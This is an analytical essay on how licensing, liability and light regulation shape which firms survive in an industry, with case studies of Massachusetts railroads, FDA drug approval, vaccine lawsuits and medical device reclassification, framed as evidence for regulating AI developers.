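# Which AI developers survive under licensing, liability or few rules

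## How rules change which firms enter, grow and survive

Governments regulate dangerous industries mainly to change how companies behave, for example by requiring drug makers to run trials and airlines to inspect their engines. But rules also change which companies exist. A costly approval process deters some founders much more than others, and a large court award bankrupts one company but not a richer rival. After a decade or two, the industry has different firms than it would have had under other rules, and its safety record depends partly on which firms those are.

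Governments are still choosing rules for the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models. Those rules might change which companies develop AI, and the new set of developers could be more careful or less careful than the current one. People debating the rules often take the current companies as given and consider only whether a law would make them more careful.

### Licensing, liability and laissez-faire

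Under licensing, a company needs official approval before it may operate or sell its product. Under liability, a company may act without prior approval but must pay for the harm it causes. Laissez-faire means few binding rules specific to the industry, so most of the pressure on firms to behave well comes from customers, investors and staff. Each regime relies on different people to recognize danger. A licensing official has to spot it in advance. A court examines an accident after it happens, which is easier, but can only collect from a company that still has money. Under laissez-faire, safety affects a firm's sales only to the extent that buyers can see it.

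Real regimes mix licensing, liability and laissez-faire. An American drug maker needs approval for a new drug and can still face lawsuits from patients who take it. Laissez-faire is the hardest of the three to find in a pure form, because property, contract and bankruptcy law operate in every market. In *The Origins of Economic Principles*, the sociologist Frank Dobbin follows the economic historian Karl Polanyi in arguing that public policy deliberately created Britain's "free market". Dowd and Dobbin make a similar case about the United States in *Origins of the myth of neo-liberalism*, where state and local governments first helped to finance the railroads and then favored price-fixing among them. The term "laissez-faire" is still useful in a narrower sense, for markets where no regulator approves the product and no special statute sets its safety standard.

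Even then, background law can decide who survives. In the nineteenth century, American bankruptcy law let insolvent railroads keep running. They no longer had to earn enough to repay their bonds, so they could undercut solvent competitors that did, and some otherwise healthy railroads failed. In *Railroads*, Dobbin (1995) concludes that early mismanagement could leave a railroad in a better competitive position than good management.

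### Selection and adaptation

An industry can become safer through adaptation, which is change within the firms that stay, or through selection, which is change in the mix of firms as they enter, grow, shrink or leave. Selection can make an industry safer by replacing more dangerous firms with safer ones, even if no firm changes its own practices.

Organizational ecology, a branch of sociology that draws on biology, studies selection mainly through the founding rate and the failure rate, which are the numbers of organizations that appear and disappear in a given period. The review *Organizational Ecology* (1990) treats how social and environmental conditions affect such rates as the best guide to how populations of organizations evolve.

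Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who founded organizational ecology in the 1970s, argued that organizations have trouble adapting because of what they called structural inertia. People prefer to deal with organizations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions. Organizations become reliable by settling into standard routines, which then make them slow to change. Inertia also increases with age and size, and organizations that try to change their core features run a higher risk of failing. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) note that pressure for accountability is especially strong where products or services carry significant risk. Patients, for example, want a licensed doctor who follows accepted procedures. If the theory is right, inertia should be strongest in the industries that governments most want to make safe, so the choice of which firms to allow in matters more there than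 elsewhere.

Firms can overcome inertia when rules change. American general hospitals and savings and loan associations changed their lines of business and their chief executives after major changes in regulation. How far firms adapt has to be established industry by industry. It is also the main factor in how much selection matters, because a government that can readily reform a careless firm has less reason to worry about having let it in.

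A related idea, imprinting, comes from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued in 1965 that organizations keep features of the period in which they were founded. A company that starts out racing for customers may build its staff, habits and ownership around speed, and keep them after the race is over. One that must satisfy an inspector before its first sale may hire people who are good at that, and they may or may not also make the product safe. Early rules could therefore keep shaping an industry long after a legislature has replaced them.

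Rules that act on one firm also affect others. In *The effects of regulatory tools on organizational populations*, Wholey and Sanchez (1991) used organizational ecology to separate the direct effects of regulation on entry, exit and market structure from its indirect ones. They derived propositions for health maintenance organizations, American companies that combine health insurance with medical care. A refused license, for example, directly affects the applicant. It indirectly helps firms already in the market, which have one fewer competitor, can charge a little more, and may survive a bad year that would otherwise have closed them. However, ecologists hold that the first firms of a new kind make it easier to found more, because investors and customers learn to trust the form, and that crowding makes it harder only later. On that view, a regulator who blocks the first few entrants could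 also prevent many later ones.

### Splitting a change in safety into its parts

Suppose that every firm has a safety score. The industry's average safety is each firm's market share multiplied by its score, added up:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here w is a firm's share of the market and s its score. Economists use the same arithmetic to explain growth in productivity. When the average changes between two dates, the change splits into these pieces:

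- Change within firms: each continuing firm's old share times the change in its score.
- Shifts of share: the change in each continuing firm's share times the gap between its old score and the old average.
- Entry: each new firm's share times the gap between its score and the old average.
- Exit: each departing firm's old share times the gap between the old average and its score.

Continuing firms whose share and score both change also add a small leftover, equal to the change in share multiplied by the change in score. The first piece in the list is adaptation, and the other three are selection.

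If two firms each have half the market, and one scores 8 and the other 4, the average score is 6. The table lists four things that could happen next.

| What happens | Market shares | Scores | New average | Where the change comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safer firm grows | 75%, 25% | 8, 4 | 7 | Shifts of share, +1 |
| Both firms improve | 50%, 50% | 9, 5 | 7 | Within firms, +1 |
| A third firm enters | 40%, 40%, 20% | 8, 4, 3 | 5.4 | Entry, −0.6 |
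| The riskier firm closes | 100% | 8 | 8 | Exit, +1; shifts of share, +1 |

In the first case, the average rises from 6 to 7 even though no firm has become safer. In the second, it rises by the same amount without selection. A regulator who watched only the average could not tell the two cases apart, and would have little idea whether to spend next year's budget on inspecting firms or screening applicants.

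In this example, the gains from selection come with higher concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index is 5,000 for two equal firms, 6,250 for a split of 75 to 25, and 10,000 once the riskier firm closes. If the safest firms were the small ones, their growth would instead reduce concentration.

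The arithmetic has two weaknesses. First, it sorts changes without explaining them. If a firm improves because it fears losing its license, the improvement counts as adaptation even though the threat of selection caused it. Second, an average weighted by market share can be the wrong measure where a single accident could be enormous. The worst firm's score matters more for that kind of danger, because a company with 1% of sales hardly affects the average but may be able to do as much damage as the market leader.

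### What approval and lawsuits cost a large firm and a small one

Licensing and liability tend to press on opposite ends of an industry.

An approval requirement can impose a fixed compliance cost, meaning that the cost of obeying the rule does not rise with the firm's size. If approval costs $10 million, it takes 1% of a year's revenue from a company with sales of $1 billion and 100% from a company with sales of $10 million. The small company must find an investor to cover the cost, sell itself to a larger company, or stay out of the market. The review may well keep out dangerous products, but its cost keeps out careful and careless small firms alike. The effect of that cost on average safety therefore depends on whether small firms in that industry are more or less dangerous than large ones.

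Liability can favor companies with few assets, because they can't pay more than they have. If an activity has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, a company that could pay in full faces an expected cost of $10 million. A company with only $50 million in assets faces an expected cost of 1% of that, or $0.5 million. A $3 million precaution that removes the danger would therefore be worth buying for the first company but not for the second.

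More generally, a firm with assets A and a probability p of causing harm H expects to pay p times the smaller of H and A. At these figures, the precaution is worth its cost only to a company with more than $300 million in assets. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, since no court can make it pay in full. In the standard analysis of the problem, published in 1986, the economist Steven Shavell showed that such firms take too little care and have too much incentive to engage in risky activities.

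The second half of Shavell's result bears on which firms survive. In the example, the rich company pays $3 million for its precaution, while the poor one skips the precaution and carries an expected cost of $0.5 million. The poor company is $2.5 million better off and can charge less. Liability alone could therefore fill a dangerous industry with thinly financed companies, and studies of oil drillers and hazardous manufacturers provide evidence on how often it does. A government can close the gap by requiring insurance or a minimum level of assets, but that requirement is a barrier to entry, especially for small firms, which makes liability somewhat like a license.

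Both examples assume that managers weigh costs in this way, but some do not. A founder may pay for the precaution out of conscience or because staff would otherwise leave, and a rich company may ignore a 1% risk that no one there wants to discuss.

### Railroads in Massachusetts, 1825 to 1922

Massachusetts kept unusually full records of its railroads, from the first charter in 1825 until the state stopped publishing annual reports in 1922. During this period, promoters founded 318 railroad companies there, with as many as 80 operating at once, and government policy toward railroads changed twice. Until about 1870, governments helped finance new lines. From then until 1897, they favored cartels, in which competitors agreed on prices. In 1897, the Supreme Court began to enforce federal laws that banned such agreements.

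In *How Policy Shapes Competition*, Dobbin and Dowd (1997) related the number of railroads founded each year to these policies. Public money increased foundings, as one would expect. Less obviously, policies that favored cartels also increased them, and antitrust law, which is meant to protect competition, reduced them. The usual ecological patterns appeared only after Dobbin and Dowd controlled for policy.

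The explanation is what a newcomer could expect to earn. Most of a railroad's costs went into track and buildings that had no other use, and in the 1880s fixed costs averaged about two-thirds of the total. If carrying a load costs $100, of which $67 is fixed, a railroad that has already laid its track gains from any price above $33. A newcomer that still has to pay for track needs $100. In a price war the incumbent can therefore charge far less than the newcomer can, and an investor who expects such a war does not build. A cartel prevented the war. Albert Fink, who organized the main cartel for traffic between the East Coast and Chicago, told Congress that only cartels could guarantee "the separate existence of a great number of competing roads." Fink was not a neutral witness, and shippers paid higher rates under the cartel, but the data on the number of firms support his claim.

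Railroad failures also rose and fell as the rules changed. In the early 1870s Massachusetts was enforcing a rule, meant to protect isolated towns from unfair fares, against charging more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line. Railroads had been using high local fares to make up for cutthroat prices between big cities, and now they had to lower the local fares too. Forty-one railroads failed between 1870 and 1875. Cartels then spread, with official encouragement, and Dobbin counts only ten failures between 1876 and 1880. A deep depression had begun in 1873, so the rules do not fully explain either figure.

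The rules also changed which railroads left. *The Market That Antitrust Built* (Dobbin and Dowd, 2000) followed the 167 companies that sold out to a buyer. Before 1897, unprofitable railroads were the most likely to sell, and concentration made no difference. After 1897, profit no longer predicted who sold, but concentration did. Each extra point of concentration, on a scale from 0 to 100, raised a railroad's yearly risk of selling by about 8%. Bankers were part of the reason. Large railroads had an interest in bankrupting weaker competitors and buying what was left, but bankers owned shares in many of the likely victims. They threatened to cut off credit to any railroad that tried it and pushed for friendly mergers instead. So the law ended one way of doing business, and bankers had a large say in what replaced it.

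Public finance influenced what kind of railroads promoters built. Towns bought shares mainly to get a station rather than to make a profit. The promoters of the New York and Oswego Midland gathered pledges of $5.7 million from fifty towns and built a zigzag line to connect them. The line reached no major city and never attracted enough traffic. This is an unusually literal case of imprinting, since nobody could move the track afterwards. Subsidy also brought in many companies that could not last. Massachusetts granted 78 charters in the 1840s, and 49 railroads failed there in the same decade.

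A lack of room for new lines could also explain why railroad foundings in Massachusetts fell after 1897, since every new charter between 1900 and 1920 went to a company taking over a failed line. But the state already had more than 2,000 miles of track by 1865, and Dobbin and Dowd chose it partly because its rail industry had matured long before antitrust enforcement began. A lack of room alone would not explain why the pattern of sales changed in 1897 either. A larger limit is that antitrust may not have the same effect elsewhere. Railroads had huge fixed costs and few competitors on each route, so price competition was perhaps more likely to deter newcomers there than in any other industry. These studies show that policy can change which firms make up an industry, but none of them measured safety, so we don't know whether the new firms are any more careful.

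William Barnett, Glenn Carroll and others, whose work Dobbin draws on, argued that in telephones and railroads a large network can improve small companies' chances of survival by giving them something to connect to. A rule that breaks up or shuts out the large firm could therefore put small ones out of business. Records of independent telephone companies in the 48 contiguous US states from 1902 to 1942 suggest that political boundaries and regulation changed how the different kinds of company competed, often in ways nobody intended.

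### Regulation and the number of firms across industries

Most regulation builds up gradually, unlike the abrupt changes in railroad policy, and its effect on the number of firms looks much smaller. *Regulation, entrepreneurship, and firm size* (Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, 2022) compared American industries from 1998 to 2015. The study measured regulation with RegData, a database that counts restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and uses machine learning to estimate which industries each rule affects. A 10% increase in these restrictions was associated with about 0.5% fewer firms.

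The fall was about the same for small firms as for those with 500 or more employees, whereas a simple fixed-cost explanation would predict a larger fall among small firms. The Mercatus Center's summary of an earlier version, also titled *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, had reported no similar change among large firms. Chambers and colleagues report a loss of employment only at small firms, of about 0.6%, but their estimate for large firms was 0.54%, nearly as big but less precise, so the contrast is weak. Their data on individual business sites support the fixed-cost explanation better, because faster growth in regulation went with fewer new sites opened by small firms but not by large ones.

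Chambers and McLaughlin held posts at Mercatus, a research center at George Mason University that generally argues for lighter regulation, and McLaughlin helped to build RegData. That is a reason to compare their results with other teams' work, but two earlier studies that used the same database disagree. Bailey and Thomas found in 2017 that regulation reduced the formation of firms, while Goldschlag and Tabarrok found no such link in 2018. Counting "shall" and "must" is also a crude measure of regulation, since a duty to file a form counts the same as a duty to run a clinical trial.

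Entry regulation appears to matter most where entry would otherwise be easy. Fisman and Sarria-Allende (2004), in *Regulation of Entry and the Distortion of Industrial Organization*, compared countries and found that heavy entry regulation went with relatively few, large firms in industries with low natural barriers. Where those barriers were high, regulation made little difference to the number of firms or their average size. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, already takes more money than most companies can raise. If the same pattern holds in AI, requiring every developer to have a license would reduce the number of smaller companies but have little effect on which companies build frontier models.

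## Drug and vaccine makers under approval rules and injury lawsuits

Prescription drugs are a better guide than comparisons across industries to how particular firms fare when a government starts to demand more of them. The United States tightened its licensing of drugs in 1962, Britain did not fully follow until 1971, and economists have used the gap to work out which firms the American rules hurt. Vaccine makers provide evidence about liability, because they faced many injury lawsuits until Congress moved most claims out of the ordinary courts.

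### What the 1962 amendments added

From 1938, an American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within a set time, the company could sell the drug. Reviews took about seven months on average. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe while the FDA was still reviewing it. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which made approval much harder to get.

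The main addition in 1962 was a requirement to prove that a drug works for the condition on its label. Companies usually did this through randomized trials in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking the drug and who was taking a placebo. The FDA also gained control over the trials. Before giving a new compound to people, a company now had to submit its animal results and its plan for human testing. Congress also removed the time limit on FDA reviews, which took an average of 27 months by 1967. The 1962 rules still largely govern American drugs, as Danzon and Keuffel (2014) note in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*. Some proposals to license AI developers are modeled on the FDA.

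New drugs soon became rarer, and fewer companies produced them. Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, counted the compounds new to the American market and measured the value of each firm's innovation by its new drugs' sales in their first three years.

| Period | New drugs | Firms with at least one new drug | Four largest firms' share of innovation | Four largest firms' share of all drug sales |
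|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–61 | 233 | 51 | 24.0% | 26.5% |
| 1962–66 | 93 | 34 | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| 1967–71 | 76 | 23 | 48.7% | 26.1% |

Part of the fall in the number of firms is to be expected, because 76 drugs will usually come from fewer companies than 233. A more revealing figure is the largest firms' share of innovation, which almost doubled in the late 1960s while their share of sales hardly changed. With so few drugs, though, a couple of best-sellers could change the innovation figure a lot.

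Large firms, unlike most small ones, could also launch a drug first in a country with lighter rules and earn money from it while the FDA deliberated. American law banned the export of drugs that the FDA had not cleared, so a company needed a factory abroad. Each of the eight most innovative firms had plants in at least eight foreign countries. In 1960–62, two-thirds of the American discoveries that reached Britain had gone on sale in the United States first, but by 1972–74 only 29% had.

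### Separating the law from everything else that changed

The drop in new drugs could have had causes other than the law. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, safety testing was becoming more elaborate for scientific reasons, and chemists may already have found the easiest drugs in the 1950s.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to isolate the law's effect by projecting how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments. He based the projection on how the number of new drugs had varied with measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions, between 1948 and 1962. Fewer drugs appeared than he projected, and he attributed the whole difference to the law. He also looked for benefits, reasoning that if the efficacy rule was keeping out useless drugs, the drugs that got through should win larger market shares than before. They did not, and panels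 of medical experts had judged fewer than 10% of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962. Peltzman concluded that the law cost patients far more than it saved them.

A forecast of this kind can show that demand doesn't explain the fall, but it attributes the effects of every other change after 1962 to the law. The test of benefits also has a weakness, because it relies on doctors recognizing which drugs work, and Congress had acted because it thought they often couldn't.

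Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of the 1962 US amendments from worldwide causes of the decline in new drugs. British companies worked with the same science and had felt the thalidomide disaster more directly, but they did not have to prove efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen threefold without the amendments, they roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. In the study's regressions, the estimated increase was a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

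That is probably an underestimate, because Britain had tightened its own safety checks in 1963 and British firms that sold in America had to meet American rules. Britain's research productivity also dropped faster than America's once Britain began to require proof of efficacy, which supports the result. However, the British figures covered only two years before the amendments, and the study used national totals, so it can't show which firms bore the cost.

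In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas (1990) again used British productivity trends as the comparison, but estimated the effect of FDA regulation separately for American firms of different sizes, measured by research spending. Smaller firms suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest firms had only moderate productivity losses and apparently gained overall, because they faced less competition and their sales rose by more than enough to compensate. According to Danzon and Keuffel, the decline in new drugs was concentrated among the smallest firms, many of which stopped doing research.

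A firm can gain from a rule that makes its own research worse. In a made-up example, twenty drugs share a $2 billion market equally, and one large firm owns ten of them and earns $1 billion. Under stricter rules, the firm has nine drugs and its rivals have five between them. Even if the market shrinks to $1.8 billion, the large firm earns about $1.16 billion.

A fixed compliance cost should produce this pattern, which is much clearer here than in the data on American industry as a whole. But these figures measure research productivity, not safety, so they can't show whether the small firms' drugs were more dangerous than others. In later work, Thomas argued that strict rules in the United States and Britain had driven out firms that were less innovative as well as smaller. If so, patients lost less than the number of firms driven out would suggest.

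### Why a fair regulator can still favor large firms

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a drug regulator that responds to patients and finds that large and familiar firms get faster decisions even when no company has more political influence than another. This result offers an alternative to regulatory capture, a common explanation for rules that help big companies, in which regulation is bent to serve the firms it governs. The paper argues that scholars often go wrong when they follow the economist George Stigler's advice to infer the real purpose of a regulation from who gains by it.

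The regulator in the model wants to keep its reputation for protecting the public. A later recall can't repair the damage from approving a dangerous drug, so the regulator treats approval as irreversible. It learns about a drug from trials, where the harm it has seen by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here μ is the drug's true rate of harm, z(t) is random noise, and σ sets the size of that noise. More time gives a better estimate of μ, but delay angers patients who want the drug. The regulator therefore waits until the benefit of approval exceeds both the expected damage from a dangerous drug and the value of learning more.

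An agency that has reviewed twenty drugs from one company has a fair idea of how careful that company is, but it knows very little about a first-time applicant and could still learn much more about it.

For example, suppose two drugs each bring benefits worth 6, and delaying a decision on either loses 1. The agency knows from experience that a familiar firm's drug will do harm of 5.5. Approving it is worth 0.5, and the agency would learn nothing by waiting, so it approves the drug at once. A newcomer's drug is equally likely to do harm of 1 or 9, so approving it immediately is worth 1 on average. If the agency waits, it learns which harm the drug does and approves it only if the harm is 1, for a gain of 5. Waiting is worth half of 5, minus 1 for the delay, or 1.5. The agency therefore makes the newcomer wait, even though the newcomer's drug is safer on average.

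Large firms have two other advantages in Carpenter's account. Patients press hardest for the first drug against a disease, so later drugs wait longer for approval even when they are better, and companies with more money can often be first. They also survive delay more easily, whereas a long review can cripple a start-up with only one product.

Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues tested the argument in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (2004), using 766 drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000, including many that the FDA had not approved. Familiarity and early entry explained as much as 70% of the large firms' advantage in approval times, and familiarity alone explained 30% to 55%. Mergers increased the advantage of familiarity. The researchers also used data on lobbying budgets to test political clout as an explanation, but found no consistent support for it.

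If Carpenter is right, hiring more reviewers might remove this bias, but shielding a regulator from industry pressure will not. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for extra staff, and the median approval time for high-priority drugs fell from 14.9 months in 1993 to 6.7 months in 2003. The economist Mary Olson found that after the change, a firm's characteristics no longer predicted its review times.

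Faster review seems to have made drugs somewhat less safe. Olson later estimated that the 1992 law increased serious adverse drug reactions by 60% to 84%, but that this harm offset only about 8% of the years of life patients gained from getting drugs sooner. A government audit found no significant change in how often drugs left the market after approval, though it did not adjust for other causes. These figures cover the whole industry, so they do not show whether small or large firms made safer drugs.

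### Approval as a certificate

Approval can also help a small company. A doctor who has no reason to trust an unknown firm may trust the FDA, so approval can give the firm some of the trust a large competitor gets from its reputation, although the firm has to pay for the approval process first.

*The Market-Expanding Role of Regulatory Approval in Medicine* (Berger, Chandra and Garthwaite, 2026) measures how approval affects a drug's use when it doesn't change what doctors may legally prescribe. American doctors can already prescribe an approved drug for other diseases, which is called off-label use. When the FDA later approved one of these uses, that use rose by 25% within a year. An earlier version, *Regulatory Approval and Expanded Market Size*, put the increase at about 40%. The effect was larger where off-label use had been small, and additional approvals for the same disease added less.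 Easier insurance coverage did not seem to be the reason, so doctors probably took approval as evidence that the drug worked.

This is only indirect evidence about newcomers, because every drug in the study was already on sale and had passed at least one review. But it suggests that doctors learn slowly from experience alone. If so, a certificate should be worth most to a firm without a track record.

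Certificates seem to help makers of generics, which are cheaper copies of existing drugs, less. Chile phased in a rule that generics must prove they act in the body like the originals. The government hoped the rule would increase buyers' trust in generics and lower prices, but *Quality Regulation and Competition* (Atal, Cuesta and Saethre, 2018) found that its effects were mostly adverse. In the United States, regulatory barriers for generics fell after 2017, and Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* reports that more makers entered and prices dropped. The cost of approval may matter more to these firms than the certificate because the compound's effects are already known from the original drug.

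### Small firms as discoverers

Until the 1980s, drug discovery relied mainly on chemistry, and large companies had an advantage because they owned big private collections of compounds. Discovery then shifted toward molecular biology, and thousands of small firms entered the field, many of them from university laboratories.

Most start-ups found promising compounds and then licensed them to a large company, sold themselves to one, or formed an alliance in which the large company paid for the late-stage trials and marketed the drug. Size still helped with approval, but a small firm could now hand over its drug before the most expensive stage. Contractors that run trials and manufacture drugs for a fee later made it easier for small firms to manage without a partner. A few start-ups, such as Genentech and Amgen, grew large enough to handle every stage themselves.

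The health-data company IQVIA reports that small drug developers, which it calls "emerging" companies, originated 65% of the new active substances launched anywhere in the world in 2020–2024, up from 43.5% in 2005–2009. Excluding drugs launched only in China, the 2020–2024 share is 58%. Van Arnum reports in *Small-Molecule Drugs & Product Innovation* that small and medium-sized companies accounted for about 75% of the chemically synthesized drugs that the FDA approved in 2025. Over the past decade, emerging companies also took 197 new substances through FDA filing and first launch themselves.

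Overall concentration stayed modest despite many mergers among large companies. Pfizer, the biggest manufacturer in 2011, had less than 10% of total sales.

This recovery is hard to explain with fixed compliance costs alone. The estimated cost of developing a new drug, including failures and the cost of capital, rose from $138 million in the 1970s to about $1.3 billion in 2005, yet small firms were discovering a growing share of drugs. Governments helped by funding basic research. The United States also encouraged universities to commercialize it and gave tax credits for rare-disease drugs. Licensing probably shaped the new firms, many of which depend on large companies as partners and buyers, much as small telephone companies needed a large network to connect to. A rule that drove out the large drug companies might now close many of the small ones too.

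### Vaccine makers and injury lawsuits

Vaccines also need FDA approval, but by the early 1980s their makers were more worried about lawsuits. The trouble began in the 1950s, when some polio vaccine made by a company called Cutter gave people polio. The New York Academy of Sciences' *Are Lawyers the Problem with Flu Vaccines* recounts that a jury found Cutter not negligent but still held it liable for $150,000. Liability for negligence should drive out careless makers, but liability without fault also gives careful makers a reason to stop selling products that attract claims.

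DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, attracted many lawsuits. Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019), a defense of vaccine safety, reports that people suing over DTP in 1984 sought $1.3 billion, more than twenty times that year's sales of the vaccine at $2.80 a dose. It accepts that the old vaccine caused more pain and fever than its successor, but denies that the suits showed it to be unsafe. Several companies worried about the cost of defending themselves even if they won, and stopped making vaccine. A committee of the National Academies found that court decisions had left manufacturers unsure of their responsibilities beyond proper manufacturing and labeling, and that this uncertainty was deterring production.

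Shavell's analysis suggests that thinly financed firms would take over, since they have less to lose in court. The lawsuits did give vaccine companies with substantial assets a reason to leave, but thinly financed firms do not seem to have replaced them, probably because a firm needed a license before it could sell vaccines.

Lawsuits were only one cause of the exits. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, report that the United States had 26 licensed vaccine makers in 1967 and 12 in 2002. The vaccine scientist Paul Offit, quoted in Vaxopedia (2016), counted 17 in 1980 and five in 2004, apparently using a narrower definition for the later count. The drop from 26 to 17 came before claims over the DTP vaccine reached their height. Danzon and Pereira attribute exits to high fixed costs combined with competition on price and quality, which tends to leave only one or a few producers of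 each vaccine.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 replaced most vaccine injury lawsuits with a compensation fund. A family that believes a covered vaccine injured their child now files a claim with a federal program, and officials called special masters decide it. The family does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. *Response to Vaccine Immunity* (2020) concludes that the act reduced manufacturers' exposure to liability.

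The number of new lawsuits over the DTP vaccine fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. Lederle, one of the makers, cut its price, and the vaccine then cost 13% less than in 1986, even with a new tax of $4.56. Presumably, a large part of the earlier price had covered the expected cost of lawsuits.

But the act did not restore the number of manufacturers, which kept falling, mainly through mergers. By the early 2000s, five of the eight vaccines that officials recommended for children each had a single American supplier. The economist Amy Finkelstein studied the 1986 act together with two later policies that raised the expected revenue from vaccines, and found that companies did run more clinical trials afterward. She found no increase in patents or animal-stage research, which suggests that companies were mostly testing vaccines they already had.

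Protection from lawsuits did not remove the cost of licensing. Recent trials of a rotavirus vaccine needed 70,000 participants, because regulators and parents accept very little risk in a product for healthy children. A company that wanted to return to the vaccine market would have had to pay for trials and a plant, then compete with a manufacturer that had already paid for both.

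## Medical devices moved to lighter review

Between 1988 and 2015, the FDA moved some types of medical device to lighter review and left similar types under the stricter review. Comparing the two groups gives better evidence on licensing than the 1962 drug law, which applied to every new drug at once. It also gives evidence on liability, because some companies whose devices moved to lighter review lost a defense against lawsuits at about the same time.

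### Three classes of device

Since 1976, the FDA has sorted devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a low-risk Class I device, such as a tongue depressor, usually only has to register its factory. A moderate-risk Class II device normally needs clearance, which requires the company to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A high-risk Class III device generally needs full approval, based on clinical evidence. The FDA also puts markedly new devices in Class III, because nobody knows their risks yet. In 2009, it gave full approval to 15 original applications and cleared about 3,000 devices.

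The usual cost estimates are $75 million for full approval and $24 million for clearance. They come from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010), which surveyed 204 companies, about a fifth of the public and venture-backed device makers in the United States. Most were early-stage firms, which may spend more on each device than experienced ones. Industry groups supported the survey, and Makower ran a device company. The figures cover all spending on stages linked to the FDA, so they probably include some testing that a careful company would do anyway. Even so, a difference of about $50 million matters in an industry where more than 80% of companies have fewer than 50 employees.

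### Who entered after the FDA relaxed review

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied medical device types that moved from Class III to Class II or from Class II to Class I. On its own initiative, the FDA moved 12 device types from Class III to Class II, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, spinal fusion implants and digital mammography machines. In 1996 and 1998, it moved many more from Class II to Class I, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, partly so that its reviewers could concentrate on riskier products.

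The study compares the change in each reclassified device type with the change in similar types that had not been reclassified. For example, if patents for daily-wear lenses rise by 15 a year after the move, and patents for extended-wear lenses, which stayed in Class III, rise by 5, the estimated effect is 10. Rogers used three comparison groups: types with similar numbers beforehand, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA reclassified later.

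This method would mislead if the FDA relaxed review just as a technology was taking off. That seems unlikely for most of these moves. The FDA took about ten years to announce the move for contact lenses, largely because the evidence it needed was in companies' confidential applications. Rogers's main analysis also excludes moves that companies had petitioned for, because patenting jumped in the year the FDA announced them.

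After the move from Class III to Class II, patents rose by about 140% and new device submissions by about 315%, relative to a comparison group with similar numbers beforehand. The number of firms submitting a device to the FDA for the first time rose by 600%, but from a very low base. It went from 0.07 a year for each device type, or one every 14 years, to about one every two years. Entry by established device makers also rose, from 0.3 to 1.7 a year. They made up about three-quarters of the additional entrants, so lighter review brought in more incumbents from neighboring markets than start-ups.

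The new firms seem to have been independent companies. Large companies might have set up subsidiaries to shield themselves from lawsuits, so Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that only one was a subsidiary. The median founding year was 2011, three years after the rules changed, and larger companies bought only two of the 20 over the next 13 years. New submissions also rose much more among firms with less FDA experience, by about 850% among those that had spent the least time in FDA review and about 50% among those that had spent the most.

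The move from Class II to Class I brought in 72% more entrants, but the evidence for this figure is weaker. Makers of Class I devices mostly don't submit them for review, so Rogers counted firms that patented in a device type for the first time, and some of those may never have sold anything. The result also depends on the statistical method. A version using logarithms gives a rise of about 10%, and another shows no clear change. The evidence that competition increased is better. Prices fell by roughly 30% for procedures that used the reclassified devices when a language model matched devices to procedures, and by about half as much when human coders did the matching.

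### Injuries after each move

The abstract of the 2025 version reports no increase in severe adverse events, but for device types moved from Class III to Class II, reported hospitalizations rose by about three a year per type, from an average of 0.25. The increase was statistically significant in the comparison Rogers prefers. The estimates from the other two comparisons were about as large but less precise. Deaths may have risen by about one a year, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change.

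These are raw counts of reports to the FDA. More companies were selling more products, so more patients were probably using them, and each device may have been no more dangerous than before. Rogers could not calculate a rate per use because too few of these device types could be matched to procedures in insurance claims.

Injuries apparently fell after devices moved from Class II to Class I. Hospitalizations were 61% to 71% lower than expected from the comparison devices, and deaths were perhaps 40% to 70% lower. Injuries per procedure also fell for the 15 device types where Rogers could calculate them. Inventors seem to have paid more attention to safety as well, since the chance that a device type had at least one new patent mentioning safety roughly doubled.

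In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution doubted the injury figures in an earlier version of the study. He noted that the FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports only in 1996, just as the first large group of devices moved to Class I. He worried that two groups with almost no reports under the old system might have diverged under the new one even without the reclassification. In the 2025 version, the reclassified device types averaged 0.14 hospitalizations a year before the move, and the estimated effect is a fall of 1.77. A count of 0.14 can't fall by that much, so reports must have risen far more for the comparison devices than for the reclassified ones.

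The 2025 version answers much of this. Following one of Fiedler's suggestions, Rogers separated the reports by source and found that reports from hospitals and other non-manufacturers fell too. Recalls of the reclassified devices also fell to about half the level for similar devices, but only from about seven years after the move. I therefore expect some real improvement in safety, but its size is very uncertain. Earlier slides by Rogers put the fall in severe events at only 25%.

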